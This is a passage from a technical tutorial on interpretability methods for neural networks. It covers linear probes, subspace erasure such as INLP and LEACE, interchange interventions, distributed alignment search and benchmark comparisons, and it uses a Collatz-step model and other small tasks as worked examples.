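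In Ouro-1.4B, a language model that runs its layers several times, the activations passed this test on problems whose answer is a + b − c. But a + b accounted for less than 1% of the variation left after removing the copies and the answer. The linear-mixture problem also returned in another form, since a + b equals the answer plus c, and the model could represent the answer and c separately instead of their sum. Replacing the contents of the a + b subspace changed the answer as predicted in about 4% of pairs, against 0.3% for a random subspace. Merin considers it unresolved whether the model uses a + b.

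A memory task gave a clearer result. Qwen2.5-7B completed the sentence "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which never names the country. Merin could read the country at the last token with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on. Through layer 20, however, replacing the entire activation there with one from a prompt about a city in another country had no effect on the answer, so the model was not using the country at that token. The country was also readable at the city's own token. Replacing only the country's subspace there, after excluding directions that encode the city's name, produced the other country's capital in 79% of pairs.

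### A readable quotient that the route does not carry

Darade and Thorat's models passed some of these controls but failed a causal test. The models give the digit at position D when N is written in base B, with N up to 999 and B from 2 to 30. For example, when N = 250, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient N/B^D is 15.625 and the digit is 15.

Probes decoded the textbook quantities in roughly the order a step-by-step calculation would need them. At the token holding D, they decoded B^D at layer 0 (R² = 1.00) and the quotient at layer 2 (R² = 0.96). They decoded the answer best at an output position in the last layer (R² = 0.94). Regression on the raw values of N, B and D predicted the quotient with an R² of only 0.50.

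The quotient result was less impressive when compared with untrained networks. At the token holding D, training closed at most 33% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one, compared with 98% for B^D. Darade and Thorat then examined whether the output positions used the information the probes had found.

They first blocked the output positions from attending to the token holding D. Blocking this attention in layers 4 to 9 barely changed the models' accuracy, and blocking it in layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91%. Also blocking it in layer 1 cut accuracy to 35%. At layer 1 the output positions read the token's activation from layer 0, but the quotient is most readable at layer 2. The models therefore seemed to depend on something available before layer 2.

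To find out what, Darade and Thorat changed the key and value vectors through which attention passes information between tokens. A token's key affects how much attention it receives, and its value is what it then passes on. At every layer, they replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the token holding D with those from a donor question, but left the token's own activations unchanged.

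If the original question has N = 250, B = 16 and D = 1, a donor that changes only N to 100 has the quotient 100/16 = 6.25. If the quotient reached the output positions through this route, the answer should change from 15 to 6. A donor that changes only B to 10 has the quotient 250/10 = 25, which should give 9 if the model still works modulo 16, or 5 if it also takes the base from the donor. But in the experiment, changing only N or only B never altered an answer, while changing D almost always did.

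Swapping D alone could not have ruled out the quotient, because changing D also changes the quotient. Darade and Thorat suggest that the quotient may be a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so operations that help the output positions combine N, B and D may create related quantities elsewhere.

The finding applies only to this route. The output positions might still compute the quotient themselves from the N and B that reach them through other connections. Darade and Thorat's broader search found mostly separate connections, about a fifth of the candidates, that were enough for the models to answer 93.4% of questions correctly.

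### Using probes to decide where to intervene

Probes remain useful for proposing hypotheses about what a model does at each layer. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to start at one node of a shuffled 16-node cycle and follow it for a given number of steps. Some models applied the same block of layers repeatedly. They fitted a probe for every intermediate node after every layer, subtracted the accuracy on shuffled labels, and in their main analyses used different cycles for fitting and testing. In a model with a repeated block, successive nodes became readable a few layers apart. In an ordinary 32-layer model that had learned the same task, no node after the starting one was readable in the first 25 layers, and then all of them became readable within five layers.

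This suggested that the repeated block moves a little along the cycle on each pass. To test this, Sesodia and colleagues copied in the activations near the answer from another run, which used the same cycle but a different starting node, and let the remaining passes finish. In two of three models, copying after the second pass always produced the other run's answer. In the third, copying after the sixth pass did. But they copied whole activations, which may contain much more than the current node. When the other run used a different cycle, only one of five models gave the answer expected if the walk continued from the copied node.

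Probes can also help rule out layers, if their failures are informative. Merin's standard probes missed copied digits in varied word problems, but they read both numbers with 96% to 100% accuracy on bare additions, where the prompts differ only in their numbers. Collatz inputs are more like the additions, so if a well-fitted probe can't read k′ at some layer and position, a simple linear code for k′ is unlikely to be there.

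Where the probe succeeds and does clearly worse on random class labels, the mean activations for k′ = 1, 2 and 3 span a plane to try in the first swaps. These means are best computed from numbers with k = 1, because the model handles k = 3 and k = 4 only when k′ = 1, and averaging over all inputs would mix differences in k into the plane.

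## Erasing a subspace to test whether the model needs it

Suppose a probe has found a candidate plane for k′ in the base-27 Collatz model. Erasure is a simple causal test that removes whatever the plane holds and checks whether the model still halves the right number of times. It doesn't require predicting what the model should output instead.

### The operation

Let h be an activation, h̄ the mean activation over many inputs, and UUᵀ the projection onto the subspace. Erasure replaces h with

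h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − h̄).

Every input then has the same coordinates inside the subspace, and its activation outside the subspace is unchanged. For example, the activation (3, 1, 2) has the coordinate 2.6 along u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the average coordinate is 2, erasing u gives (2.64, 0.52, 2). The rest of the network runs as usual on the edited activation.

Some researchers leave out h̄, which sets the coordinates to zero. But as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes, zero is an arbitrary point. If the coordinates for k′ = 1, 2 and 3 were 10, 11 and 12, zero would be far from any value the later blocks received in training, and the model might fail for that reason alone. Replacing the coordinates with their mean keeps what all inputs share and removes only what varies between them. But in image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*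 (2018) found that setting directions to zero did much less damage than setting them to their means.

Replacing an activation with any fixed value can also do more than delete information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use "spoofing" for cases where the replacement makes the model treat the input as a different one or as unlike any it was trained on. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the model's performance least. They tested this on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model completes with a name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing with zero and 33% as much as replacing with the mean.

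Spoofing could also hide an effect in the Collatz model. If the three values of k′ are evenly spaced along a line, the mean over the inputs the model handles corresponds to k′ ≈ 1.4, which later blocks might treat as 1. The model would then still be correct on the 65% of those inputs where k′ is 1, even if the erasure had removed all information about k′. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for each value of k′.

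### How many directions to remove

Removing a single probe's direction is rarely enough, because another probe can often find the variable along a different direction. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a classifier, removes its directions, fits another to what remains, and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still tell them apart with 85.0% accuracy, so the information remained in a nonlinear form.

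In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test whether BERT uses grammatical properties to predict words. They erased these properties from its activations and measured how well it still predicted words. Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut accuracy from 94% to 62%. Erasing the markers for where phrases start had almost no effect on word prediction, although a probe could read them with 85% accuracy (always guessing the more common answer would score 59%).

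INLP can remove far more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. It then derives a formula for the smallest edit that makes the class means equal, without iteration. The edit rescales the activations so they vary equally in all directions, removes the subspace that correlates with the variable, and undoes the rescaling. For parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for INLP.

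The same theorem applies to the plane through the mean activations for k′ = 1, 2 and 3. The overall mean is a weighted average of these three points, so it also lies in the plane, and erasing the plane moves all three class means to the overall mean. Erasing two dimensions is therefore enough to prevent any linear probe from decoding k′ on the inputs used to compute the means. If those inputs all had k = 1, a probe might still succeed at k = 2, where k′ could be encoded differently.

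### Random subspaces and fresh probes

Almost any edit to a model's activations lowers its accuracy somewhat. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions, and counted a drop in accuracy as evidence only if it was larger than the drop from removing random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the study in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that this control can overturn a result. To erase grammatical dependency labels, INLP fitted 779 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations. Accuracy fell to 8.7%, but removing random directions lowered it to 4.7%. When they erased only the differences between class means, accuracy fell to 79.5%, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 94.0%.

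This control is easy to pass when the subspace is small, because two random directions out of 512 hold very little of an activation, while a plane that separates classes may hold a lot. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used a harder comparison on whole attention heads and MLP blocks in five language models. For most of their six tasks, removing the components important for the task did more harm than removing random ones. But removing the components important for a different task did about as much harm, with an average difference of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they chose the components. The Collatz equivalent would be to erase a subspace of equal size that encodes something else, such as the first digit of n.

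If accuracy does not drop, the erasure may not have removed the variable. To check, the experimenter has to fit a fresh probe to the erased activations, because a probe fitted before the edit reads exactly the direction that the edit removes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) removed the direction of a binary property and found the property still fully decodable, so it drew no causal conclusion from the model's unchanged behaviour.

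*Refit the Probe* (2026) includes this check in its test. In one model, 23 directions had to be removed before a fresh probe's accuracy on parity (whether a number is odd or even) fell to 51.4%, close to the chance level of 50%. Removing them did not hurt the model's performance. In other cases, the search reached its limit of 100 directions in a layer only 128 wide. Removing even a random subspace of that size damaged performance, so erasure can't reveal much about a variable spread that widely.

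### Parity in a one-step Collatz model

Gomezjurado used erasure to study an encoder–decoder model during training on a single Collatz step in base 8. By training step 2,000, a probe could read parity from the encoder's last layer with 99.7% accuracy, but only 38% of the model's answers were correct. Its answers improved little over the following tens of thousands of training steps.

At each checkpoint, Gomezjurado fitted a linear parity probe to the encoder's activations, averaged over digit positions, then set the activations' coordinate along the probe's weight vector to zero at every position before the decoder read them. At step 18,000 this erasure lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. By step 22,000 the drop was 0.3 points, and the effect stayed negligible once training had converged. Gomezjurado suggests that the decoder relies on a simple linear cue early on and later reads parity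 in a more robust and distributed way.

The trained decoder must still need parity despite the late result, because without it the decoder could not tell whether to output n/2 or 3n + 1 and would be wrong on about half of all inputs. The decoder sees n only through the encoder's activations, so parity must have reached it outside the erased direction. It could come from other parity directions, or from the identity of the last digit, which determines parity in base 8. Gomezjurado does not report refitting a probe to measure how much parity remained.

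The early drop is easier to accept as evidence that the model uses the subspace, but Gomezjurado reports no random-direction control for it either. Some of the 8.2-point drop could come from general damage to a decoder that was still fragile at that stage. The timing is also unclear, because Gomezjurado places step 18,000 just before the jump in accuracy, while the main accuracy curve in the same paper jumps near step 44,000.

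Other experiments in the paper suggest that the decoder limits the model's learning. A new decoder paired with a trained, frozen encoder reached 70% accuracy at step 24,000, compared with step 66,000 when both parts started from scratch. A trained decoder did not help a new encoder. However, the benefit of the trained encoder varied between runs, and with one other random seed the model that used it ended at 54.4% accuracy, compared with 94.4% from scratch. A transplanted encoder also carries over everything it has learned, so its benefit is not evidence about parity in particular.

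### Depth and distance in nested brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval compare erasing a subspace with cutting a connection. Their two-layer models read nested brackets such as ([{}]) and predict the next token. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the innermost one still open. Depth is the number of brackets open at a position, and distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms.

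Probes on the last layer's activations gave estimates that correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The distance probe was poor in absolute terms, with an R² below zero. Erasing the depth subspace had no effect on accuracy in four models trained on harder bracket sequences, in which depth was easier to decode (R² between 0.71 and 0.89). For distance, Sharma and colleagues erased subspaces of increasing size and measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions from their openers:

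| Dimensions removed (of 64) | Drop, distance subspace | Drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

By contrast, blocking the single attention link to the opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on the harder sequences, while blocking a random link lowered it by only 0.014.

Unusually, erasing random subspaces as a control does far more harm than erasing the distance subspace. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the distance subspace has no special causal role. Another possibility is that the activations barely vary along the directions the probe found, as can happen with least-squares probes, so erasing those directions hardly changes anything.

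The location of the erasure matters more. Sharma and colleagues fitted the probes to the output of the final block and apparently erased the subspaces there too. Attention has already retrieved the opening bracket by that point, so erasing the subspaces there can't show whether attention used depth or distance to find it. It can show that the last step, from activation to output, doesn't need them.

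A further experiment suggests that it did. Attention compares a query vector from the closing bracket with a key vector from each earlier token. Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys and recomputed the attention weights. The correct opener normally receives at least 98% of the attention. Removing 8, 16 or 32 dimensions lowered its share by 78, 82 and 89 percentage points, respectively. Removing them from only the queries or only the keys also did serious harm. Keeping only those dimensions was harmful too, so attention depends on more than the probe captures.

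Sharma and colleagues compare these drops with the weak effects of erasure in the residual stream, not with the effects of erasing random directions from the queries and keys. Since random erasure was so destructive elsewhere in these models, some of the effect may be general damage. Even so, they write that attention probably uses the decodable geometry, so their headline result is best read as a claim about one place in the network.

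### Damage, redundancy and recomputation

Even a drop larger than the random control's may come from spoofing or from removing other information in the same subspace. Elazar and colleagues check for the second problem by giving the true labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. Accuracy returned to 97% when they restored coarse part-of-speech labels but reached only 74% with dependency labels, so erasing the dependency information must have removed something else as well.

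If accuracy doesn't drop, the model may have a spare copy of the information. Sharma and colleagues found one when they trained small transformers to match a verb to its subject. In three of four training runs, blocking the link from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information also travelled through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both routes. A dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component while the main component works, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main component first, then systematically looks for others whose removal has become more harmful.

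A component that appears to act as a backup after an ablation may also have been active all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds attention heads that oppose other heads even in the intact model. If a head always cancels part of another's contribution, it has less to cancel once that contribution is removed, so the output changes less than expected.

Later layers can also recompute the variable. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on subsequent layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. The Collatz encoder could likewise recompute k′ from the digits of n, which are still there. One remedy, from *LEACE*, is to erase the variable after every layer, fitting each erasure to activations changed by the previous ones. Doing this for parts of speech raised the prediction loss of the language model LLaMA-7B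 from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69.

The kind of error a model makes after an erasure is often more informative than the size of the drop in performance. After part-of-speech information was erased, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final", as one would expect if it could no longer tell parts of speech apart. In the Collatz model, the input n = 19 has k = 2, k′ = 2 and the answer 11. If the erasure removes only k′ and the model falls back on k′ = 1, the output should be 44/2 = 22. If it removes the whole class and the model falls back on k = k′ = 1, the formula gives 14.5, and the model might output a nearby whole number. Outputs unrelated to either would suggest general damage.

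An output of 22 would still not identify what the subspace stored. If it stored k + k′ and later layers subtracted k, erasing it to the mean would also give 22, because the average total over the inputs the model handles is 3, which would leave 3 − 2 = 1. Other inputs might distinguish the two cases, but only if later layers process an average as they would a real value.

That assumption is hard to check. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used independent probes to score edits that switch or remove BERT's representation of a noun as singular or plural. In the final layer, the best linear method for switching the value scored a perfect 1.00 for completeness, while the two methods for removing it scored 0.33 and 0.30. They suspect a basic problem with removal, because every English noun has a grammatical number, so there is no natural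 example of an erased activation. Every odd number likewise has a k′, so no unedited run shows what the Collatz model does without one.

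## Swapping and setting the value in a subspace

Erasing k′ puts the Collatz model in a state that no odd number produces. An interchange intervention partly avoids this problem because it takes the new value of k′ from the model's run on another number.

### The subspace swap

As before, the columns of U are r perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. If h_base and h_source are the base and source activations at one layer and token position, the swap replaces h_base with

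h′ = h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base).

The projection UUᵀ keeps only the part of the difference between the source and base activations that lies in the subspace. The edited activation therefore has the source's coordinates inside the subspace and the base's coordinates outside it.

For example, take h_base = (3, 1, 0), h_source = (1, 5, 2) and the single direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between source and base is (−2, 4, 2), and its dot product with u is 2/√2 = √2. Adding √2u = (1, 1, 0) to the base gives h′ = (4, 2, 0). Its coordinate along u is 6/√2 ≈ 4.24, the same as the source's. The component of the base orthogonal to u, (1, −1, 0), is unchanged. Swapping the full activation would have given (1, 5, 2).

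The result depends on the subspace but not on the choice of directions that span it, because any two perpendicular unit vectors in the same plane give the same UUᵀ. A successful swap is therefore evidence about the plane as a whole and doesn't single out any axis within it.

### Setting and steering

Two related edits also leave the weights frozen. One sets the subspace to its average for a target value v by replacing h_source in the same formula with μ_v, the mean activation over many inputs for which the variable equals v. The other adds a steering vector, h′ = h_base + αd, where d is a direction and α is a strength the experimenter chooses. The direction d is often the difference between two class means.

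Suppose k′ is encoded along one direction, with mean coordinates of 10 for k′ = 3, 7 for k′ = 2 and 4 for k′ = 1. A base with k′ = 3 has the coordinate 11, and a source with k′ = 1 has 4.5. Swapping changes the base's coordinate from 11 to 4.5, and setting it to the mean for k′ = 1 changes it to 4. Steering adds the difference between the two means, −6, and changes it to 5. On a base with k′ = 2 and the coordinate 7, the same steering vector gives 1, which may be lower than any value the later layers received in training.

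A swap inserts coordinates that the model itself produced on a source input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, reports that several research groups prefer swaps to noise or constants for this reason. But a swap also copies anything else the subspace holds about the source input, such as k or some of the digits.

Setting averages out most of those details. If it works as well as swapping, the code for k′ is probably enough by itself. Setting can also distinguish between hypotheses about what the subspace holds. Suppose the base is 19, with k = 2, k′ = 2 and apex 44, and the subspace is set to its mean over inputs with k = 1 and k′ = 1. If the subspace holds k′, the output should be 22. If it holds the class label, k also changes to 1 and the formula gives 14.5. If it holds k + k′, the total becomes 2, which leaves no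 halvings, and the output should be 44. A failure is harder to interpret, because the average of a curved or clustered set of activations may not resemble any of them.

Steering gives weaker evidence than swapping or setting the value. It can show that the output is sensitive to a direction. For example, smoothly increasing α might change the answer for input 37 from 7 to 14 and then to 28. But the experimenter can keep raising α until the output changes, whereas swapping and setting have no such free parameter. The final coordinate after steering also depends on the base run's starting coordinate.

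All three edits may produce a combination of edited subspace and unedited remainder that never occurs naturally. Even a swap can therefore push activations along a dormant direction, which barely varies on ordinary inputs but affects the output.

### Distributed alignment search

U can come from a probe or a set of class means, but the model may use different directions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace from the outcomes of swaps.

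Earlier work had usually matched variables with groups of neurons, where each neuron is one coordinate of an activation. The paper uses a two-neuron network to show how this can fail. The network computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. It rotates (x₁, x₂) by 20° to get its hidden activation (h₁, h₂), and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28).

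With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying x₁ should make the answer true. But copying the neuron h₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54, so the answer stays false. Copying along the rotated direction (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28) and makes the answer true, so the network stores x₁ along a direction that combines both neurons.

DAS finds such directions as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions for each variable, and starts from a random rotation matrix R.
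2. For each training pair, R turns the base and source activations into new coordinates, z = Rh. The first r coordinates belong to one variable, the next block to another, and so on.
3. The source's values replace the base's in the chosen block. The inverse rotation turns the result back into an ordinary activation, and the network finishes its run.
4. A loss compares the network's output with the output that the causal graph predicts after the same swap. Gradient descent changes R to reduce this loss, while the network and the graph stay fixed.
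5. The researcher freezes R and measures IIA on pairs that played no part in training.

With one variable, the first r rows of R are the columns of U, so the edit is the subspace swap above. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the predicted output. For the base 37 and the source 13, the target is 14, an answer that neither input normally gives. The network's weights don't change, so training can only search for directions whose contents already produce this answer when swapped.

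The coordinates outside the chosen blocks keep the base's values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as an extra subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. That description fits when every variable in the algorithm has its own block. If researchers fit a block only for k′, the remaining coordinates also have to carry k and whatever else the model needs to compute the apex.

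Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on small networks that take two pairs of objects and decide whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. The proposed graph first computes whether each pair is equal. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for these two variables, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search. In the third layer, DAS was at chance (50%). These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training data, so they show how well a rotation can fit but not how well it generalizes.

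Perfect IIA can also hide a simpler representation. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, and found a subspace with 100% IIA for whether one word entails the other, as "taxi" entails "car". They then fitted a second rotation inside this subspace and found a part that encoded the identity of a single word with 97% to 98% IIA, so the subspace seemed to hold the two words, with later layers computing their relation. The same check on the equality network gave 51%, so its subspace held the relation itself. In the Collatz model, one could similarly search a successful k′ subspace for the last binary digits of n, from which later layers could compute k′.

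### Boundless DAS and the price-tagging task

DAS requires the researcher to choose r, and trying every size is impractical when activations have thousands of dimensions. Boundless DAS, which *Interpretability at Scale* introduced, learns the size as well. For one variable, it gives rotated coordinate number i approximately the weight

w_i = σ((b − i)/β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The boundary b is learned, and β controls how sharp it is. Edited coordinate i is w_i times the source's value plus (1 − w_i) times the base's, where w_i is the coordinate's weight. If b = 4.5 and β = 1, coordinate 4 has a weight of 0.62 and coordinate 5 has 0.38, so training can still shift the boundary gradually. At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01. Training lowers β towards zero, and the final evaluation uses only weights of 0 and 1.

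The researchers asked Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters and 4,096-dimensional activations, whether a price lay within a bracket. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They compared four graphs, each of which solves the task perfectly. They searched seven layers and every token from the first digit of the price onwards, and kept the best of three runs.

| What the graph stores | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA with Boundless DAS |
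|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | about 50% | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | about 50% | 86% |
| The midpoint of the bracket | about 60% | 70% |
| The two bounds together | about 60% | 72% |

A random rotation scores 60%, so 70% is only a small improvement. The two graphs that store comparisons beat this baseline by much more. They are also compatible, since the first stores one of the two comparisons that the second stores.

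The subspaces also transferred well, which is more persuasive. The researchers fitted a rotation using only the bracket $5.49 to $8.49, then froze it and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 94% on the first bracket and 95% on the second. It was 83% both when they added irrelevant text before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

The successful subspaces took up 5% to 10% of the activation space, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions for a yes-or-no variable. A single direction can in principle hold such a variable, so the learned size is best read as sufficient, not as the smallest possible.

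The researchers also ran Boundless DAS on an untrained network of the same design. IIA in the first layer reached 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most frequent answer, but fell to 0% on all the transfer tests. A search over thousands of dimensions can evidently find some way to push a network towards "yes" or "no", so it is necessary to test whether the result transfers to new conditions.

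### Choosing the layer, position and dimension

A variable is present at a given location only from when the model computes it until later layers have used it. Pîslar and colleagues found this in their addition model, where the total replaced the separate numbers between layers 4 and 11. In Alpaca, the comparisons were easiest to swap at a token shortly after the price around layer 10, and later at the final token. IIA dropped at the tokens in between. Searching across layers at only one of these positions would have missed the other.

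The base-27 Collatz encoder offers up to 36 combinations of layer and position. Swapping at a single position could also fail because the decoder reads k′ from a copy elsewhere, so the experiment should also swap the same subspace at all positions together. A location where the swap ought to fail is a useful control. *Interpretability at Scale* used the token before the price, where Alpaca has not yet seen the price. In the Collatz model, a single digit's activation before any attention would work, since one base-27 digit carries almost no information about k′.

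Researchers who search many places in a model and keep the best score tend to select results that were partly luck. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark therefore fits subspaces on one set of data, chooses settings on another, and computes the final score on further test sets. Separating the data matters more as researchers try more layers, positions, dimensions and random starts.

A separate plot should show IIA on held-out pairs against the subspace dimension r. If each of the three values of k′ corresponds to one point, two dimensions are enough to hold all three, so IIA should rise steeply up to r = 2 and then level off. A slow climb over hundreds of dimensions would suggest that the fitted subspace contains other information, such as class labels or digits, that happens to produce the right answers.

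At large r, the curve should fall again, because the subspace has to include directions that carry k and the rest of n. At the extreme, swapping everything the decoder reads gives the source's odd answer instead of the even number predicted for a lower k′, so IIA falls to zero on sources that the model answers correctly. Geiger and colleagues found both the rise and the fall in BERT, where they gave each of two variables 64, 128 or 256 of the 768 dimensions. In layer 9, IIA rose from 96% to 99% and then 100%, while in layer 11 it rose from 91% to 92% and then fell to 86%.

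Without such a plot, a score at a single size can be hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues found similar results with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, so the exact choice is less of a concern in their case. But these results don't show whether far fewer dimensions would have been enough.

### Baselines and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Swapping the full activation shows how far an edit at that place can move the answer towards the source's. If this swap has no effect but swapping a subspace at the same place changes the answer, the subspace result is suspect. However, the full swap does not set an upper limit on IIA, because it also replaces information that should come from the base.

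The other baselines vary how the directions are chosen. Random subspaces of the same dimension show what score to expect by chance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, without using the variable. Probes find directions using the variable's labels but not the effects of swaps. If DAS does no better than these, training on counterfactual outputs has added little. The probe baseline should use ridge regression or class means, because a least-squares direction may fail even when the model uses the variable.

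Mueller and colleagues compared methods on several language models and tasks, mostly using IIA. One task is multiple choice, where the graph first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. These two variables normally change together, but using different letters in the base and source separates them. Suppose the base has options A, B, C and D with D correct, and the source has options P, Q, R and S with Q correct. Swapping the position should give B, the second letter in the base, while swapping the letter should give Q.

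Only DAS used the graph to construct its directions. The other methods started with neurons, PCA directions or the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set), and a trained mask then chose which of these to swap. The scores below are percentages for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

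| Method | Position of the correct option | Continent of a city | Country of a city | Carry in an addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over PCA directions | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Full activation | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

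DAS did best in all four columns and in most of the benchmark. The full activation scored worst in each column, which confirms that it is not an upper limit on IIA. More surprisingly, PCA and autoencoder features generally did no better than plain neurons, although researchers often present autoencoder features as natural units for interpretation. Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA did especially badly on multiple choice because that task had only about 100 training examples.

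DAS's lead doesn't mean that each variable occupies a small subspace. The researchers gave DAS 16 dimensions for the position and the carry, an eighth of the residual stream for facts about cities, and half of it for the letter of the answer. They also did not search thoroughly for the best settings or include probe directions. The carry results were weak for every method, and in Gemma 2 2B the neuron mask beat DAS, 43% to 35% at each method's best layer.

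Later entries improved some of these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a variant of DAS that raised the best-layer score for a city's country from 64% to 79% in Llama-3.1 8B but left the score for the carry at 65%. The variant adds a non-linear step, and Arad and colleagues warn that more flexible maps need extra controls because such maps may learn the variable themselves. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models the local geometry of activations without using the graph, then trains a mask to select components. This method consistently beat the other unsupervised methods and was often competitive with supervised ones.

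### What a middling IIA means

An IIA of 70% or 80% could mean that the graph holds for only some inputs, that the graph is wrong but agrees with the right one on many pairs, or that the network combines several algorithms. Telling these apart requires looking at which swaps succeed.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, then swap the candidate subspace between pairs of inputs in both directions. They link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted outputs, and search for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. Without this last step, a high IIA within a bucket would be nearly circular, because the researchers chose the bucket's inputs for their successful swaps.

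Their simplest example is a GPT-2 small model that computes "(A and B) or C" with 99.7% accuracy, where A, B and C are each true half the time. At an early position, DAS found a subspace with an IIA of about 78% for the final output. The buckets divided according to whether "A and B" was true, which suggested that the subspace held only C.

A calculation supports this reading. Suppose the swap copies only C, while the graph predicts that it copies the whole output. The result differs from the graph's prediction only when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between base and source. If A, B and C are independent, this happens with probability 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16. A subspace that held only C would therefore score about 81% as an encoding of the output, close to the observed 78%. The graph has the wrong variable, even though the score looks like partial success.

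The calculation also shows why a high score within a bucket is not always informative. Successful swaps are informative when "A and B" is false, because the output then equals C. When "A and B" is true, the output is true whatever C is, so an edit with no effect would pass every time. Besides using the buckets, Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on "A and B" and found subspaces for the missing variables.

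Li and colleagues also studied a model that reads ten short statements about different people and answers a question about one of them. The graph stored the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs passed the test overall, but the graph worked well for the first three statements and the last, and poorly for the six in between. The IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a classifier that used only the statement's position. Here the graph does seem to describe the model on a definable set of inputs.

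In a third, less encouraging case, a variant of DAS had found a subspace for the language spoken in a city, but its IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%. Within buckets made up mostly of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities, IIA was about 98%. But swapping between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so an edit that did nothing would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace fails to encode language in general, and the high scores within buckets are little evidence that it encodes even English and Spanish.

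Explaining a model that uses a mixture of algorithms takes several graphs. Pîslar and colleagues assign each input to one of the candidate graphs, as long as the inputs assigned to that graph maintain a chosen level of IIA. The remaining inputs go to the trivial graph, which stores only the final answer. They measure the explanation's strength by the share of inputs assigned to nontrivial graphs.

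They tried this on a GPT-2 small model that evaluates expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When they required an IIA of 100%, one combination of two graphs covered 88% of the inputs, while each graph alone covered less than half. When they required only 80%, every graph covered all the inputs, alone or in combination, so this threshold was too lenient to distinguish between the algorithms in this task.

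Several mechanisms can also compete on the same input. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models choose a pronoun for a person mentioned earlier when someone else has been mentioned since. A model could use the pronoun already given for that person, the most recent pronoun, or the pronoun stereotypically associated with the person's job. In Llama-3.1 8B, Boundless DAS found subspaces for these mechanisms with best IIAs of 78%, 78% and 74%.

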